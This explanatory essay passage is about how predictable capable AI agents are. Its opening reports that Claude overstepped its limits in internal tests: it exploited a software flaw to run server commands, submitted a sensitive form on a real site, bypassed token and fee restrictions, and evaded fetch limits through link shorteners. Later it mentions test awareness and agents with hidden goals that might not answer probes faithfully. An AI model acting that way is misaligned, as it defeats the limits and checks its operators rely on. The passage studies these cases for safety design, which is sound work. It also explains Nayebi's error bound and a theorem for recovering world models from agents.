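On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported four milder kinds of surprise in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

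Claude's use of link shorteners is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy. A limit stopped Claude from fetching certain pages directly, so it found a close substitute that the limit did not cover. Designers could have predicted that a persistent agent would look for another way to the page, though perhaps not which one it would find. Cutting off web access closes all such routes without anyone having to list them.

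### What designers can still know

Some predictions don't get worse as agents improve. When a causal diagram rules out an instrumental goal, it does so however well the agent plans. A better planner can even be more predictable if its objective directly rewards the conduct that designers want. In Nayebi's design with five ranked scores, the bound on failures depends on

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{planning}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{scores}},$$

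where the first term measures how far the agent falls short of the best plan and the second how wrong its learned scores are. Greater skill at planning shrinks the first term. It does nothing for the second, so designers still have to get the scores right in situations they have not tested.

Designers may also be able to find out what an agent expects its actions to do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, even if the agent was not built to plan. They also prove that an algorithm can recover this model from the policy alone.

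In this method, researchers give the agent a series of either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. Suppose they want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. In a simplified version, they tell the robot either to press a blue button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or to press a red button and then have it open more than $k$ times. A competent robot presses red when $k$ is small and blue when $k$ is large. If it switches at around $k = 30$, its policy implies that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time.

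Let $p$ be the true probability of some result of an action and $\hat p$ the recovered estimate. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this gives the following limits on the error:

| True probability | Goals of up to 101 steps | Goals of up to 10,001 steps |
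|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 |

The estimates improve as the agent learns to handle longer goals, so more capable agents are easier to understand in this respect. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate model of its surroundings if it achieves that rate on long enough goals. The result also suggests why test awareness might grow with capability, since an agent with such a model has more chances to notice that a test differs from ordinary use.

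The theorem gives the least information about rare events. In the bottom row, the error for the shorter goals can be almost five times the true probability, so an agent can be competent without knowing that the event is possible. The proof also assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with rules that never change and every state reachable from every other. The last condition excludes permanent shutdown and any irreversible catastrophe. Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumption of competence, but they prove that nobody can recover anything useful from the policy of an agent trained only on immediate results. Designers who make an agent short-sighted for safety may therefore lose this way of inspecting it.

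A recovered model contains the agent's predictions but doesn't reveal its goal, because the researchers supply the goals. If designers also knew the agent's real goal, they could search the model by computer for the plans that best achieve it, and so find some strategies they would never have thought of themselves. But an agent with a hidden goal might not pursue the researchers' either-or goals faithfully, and the theorem would then not apply to it.
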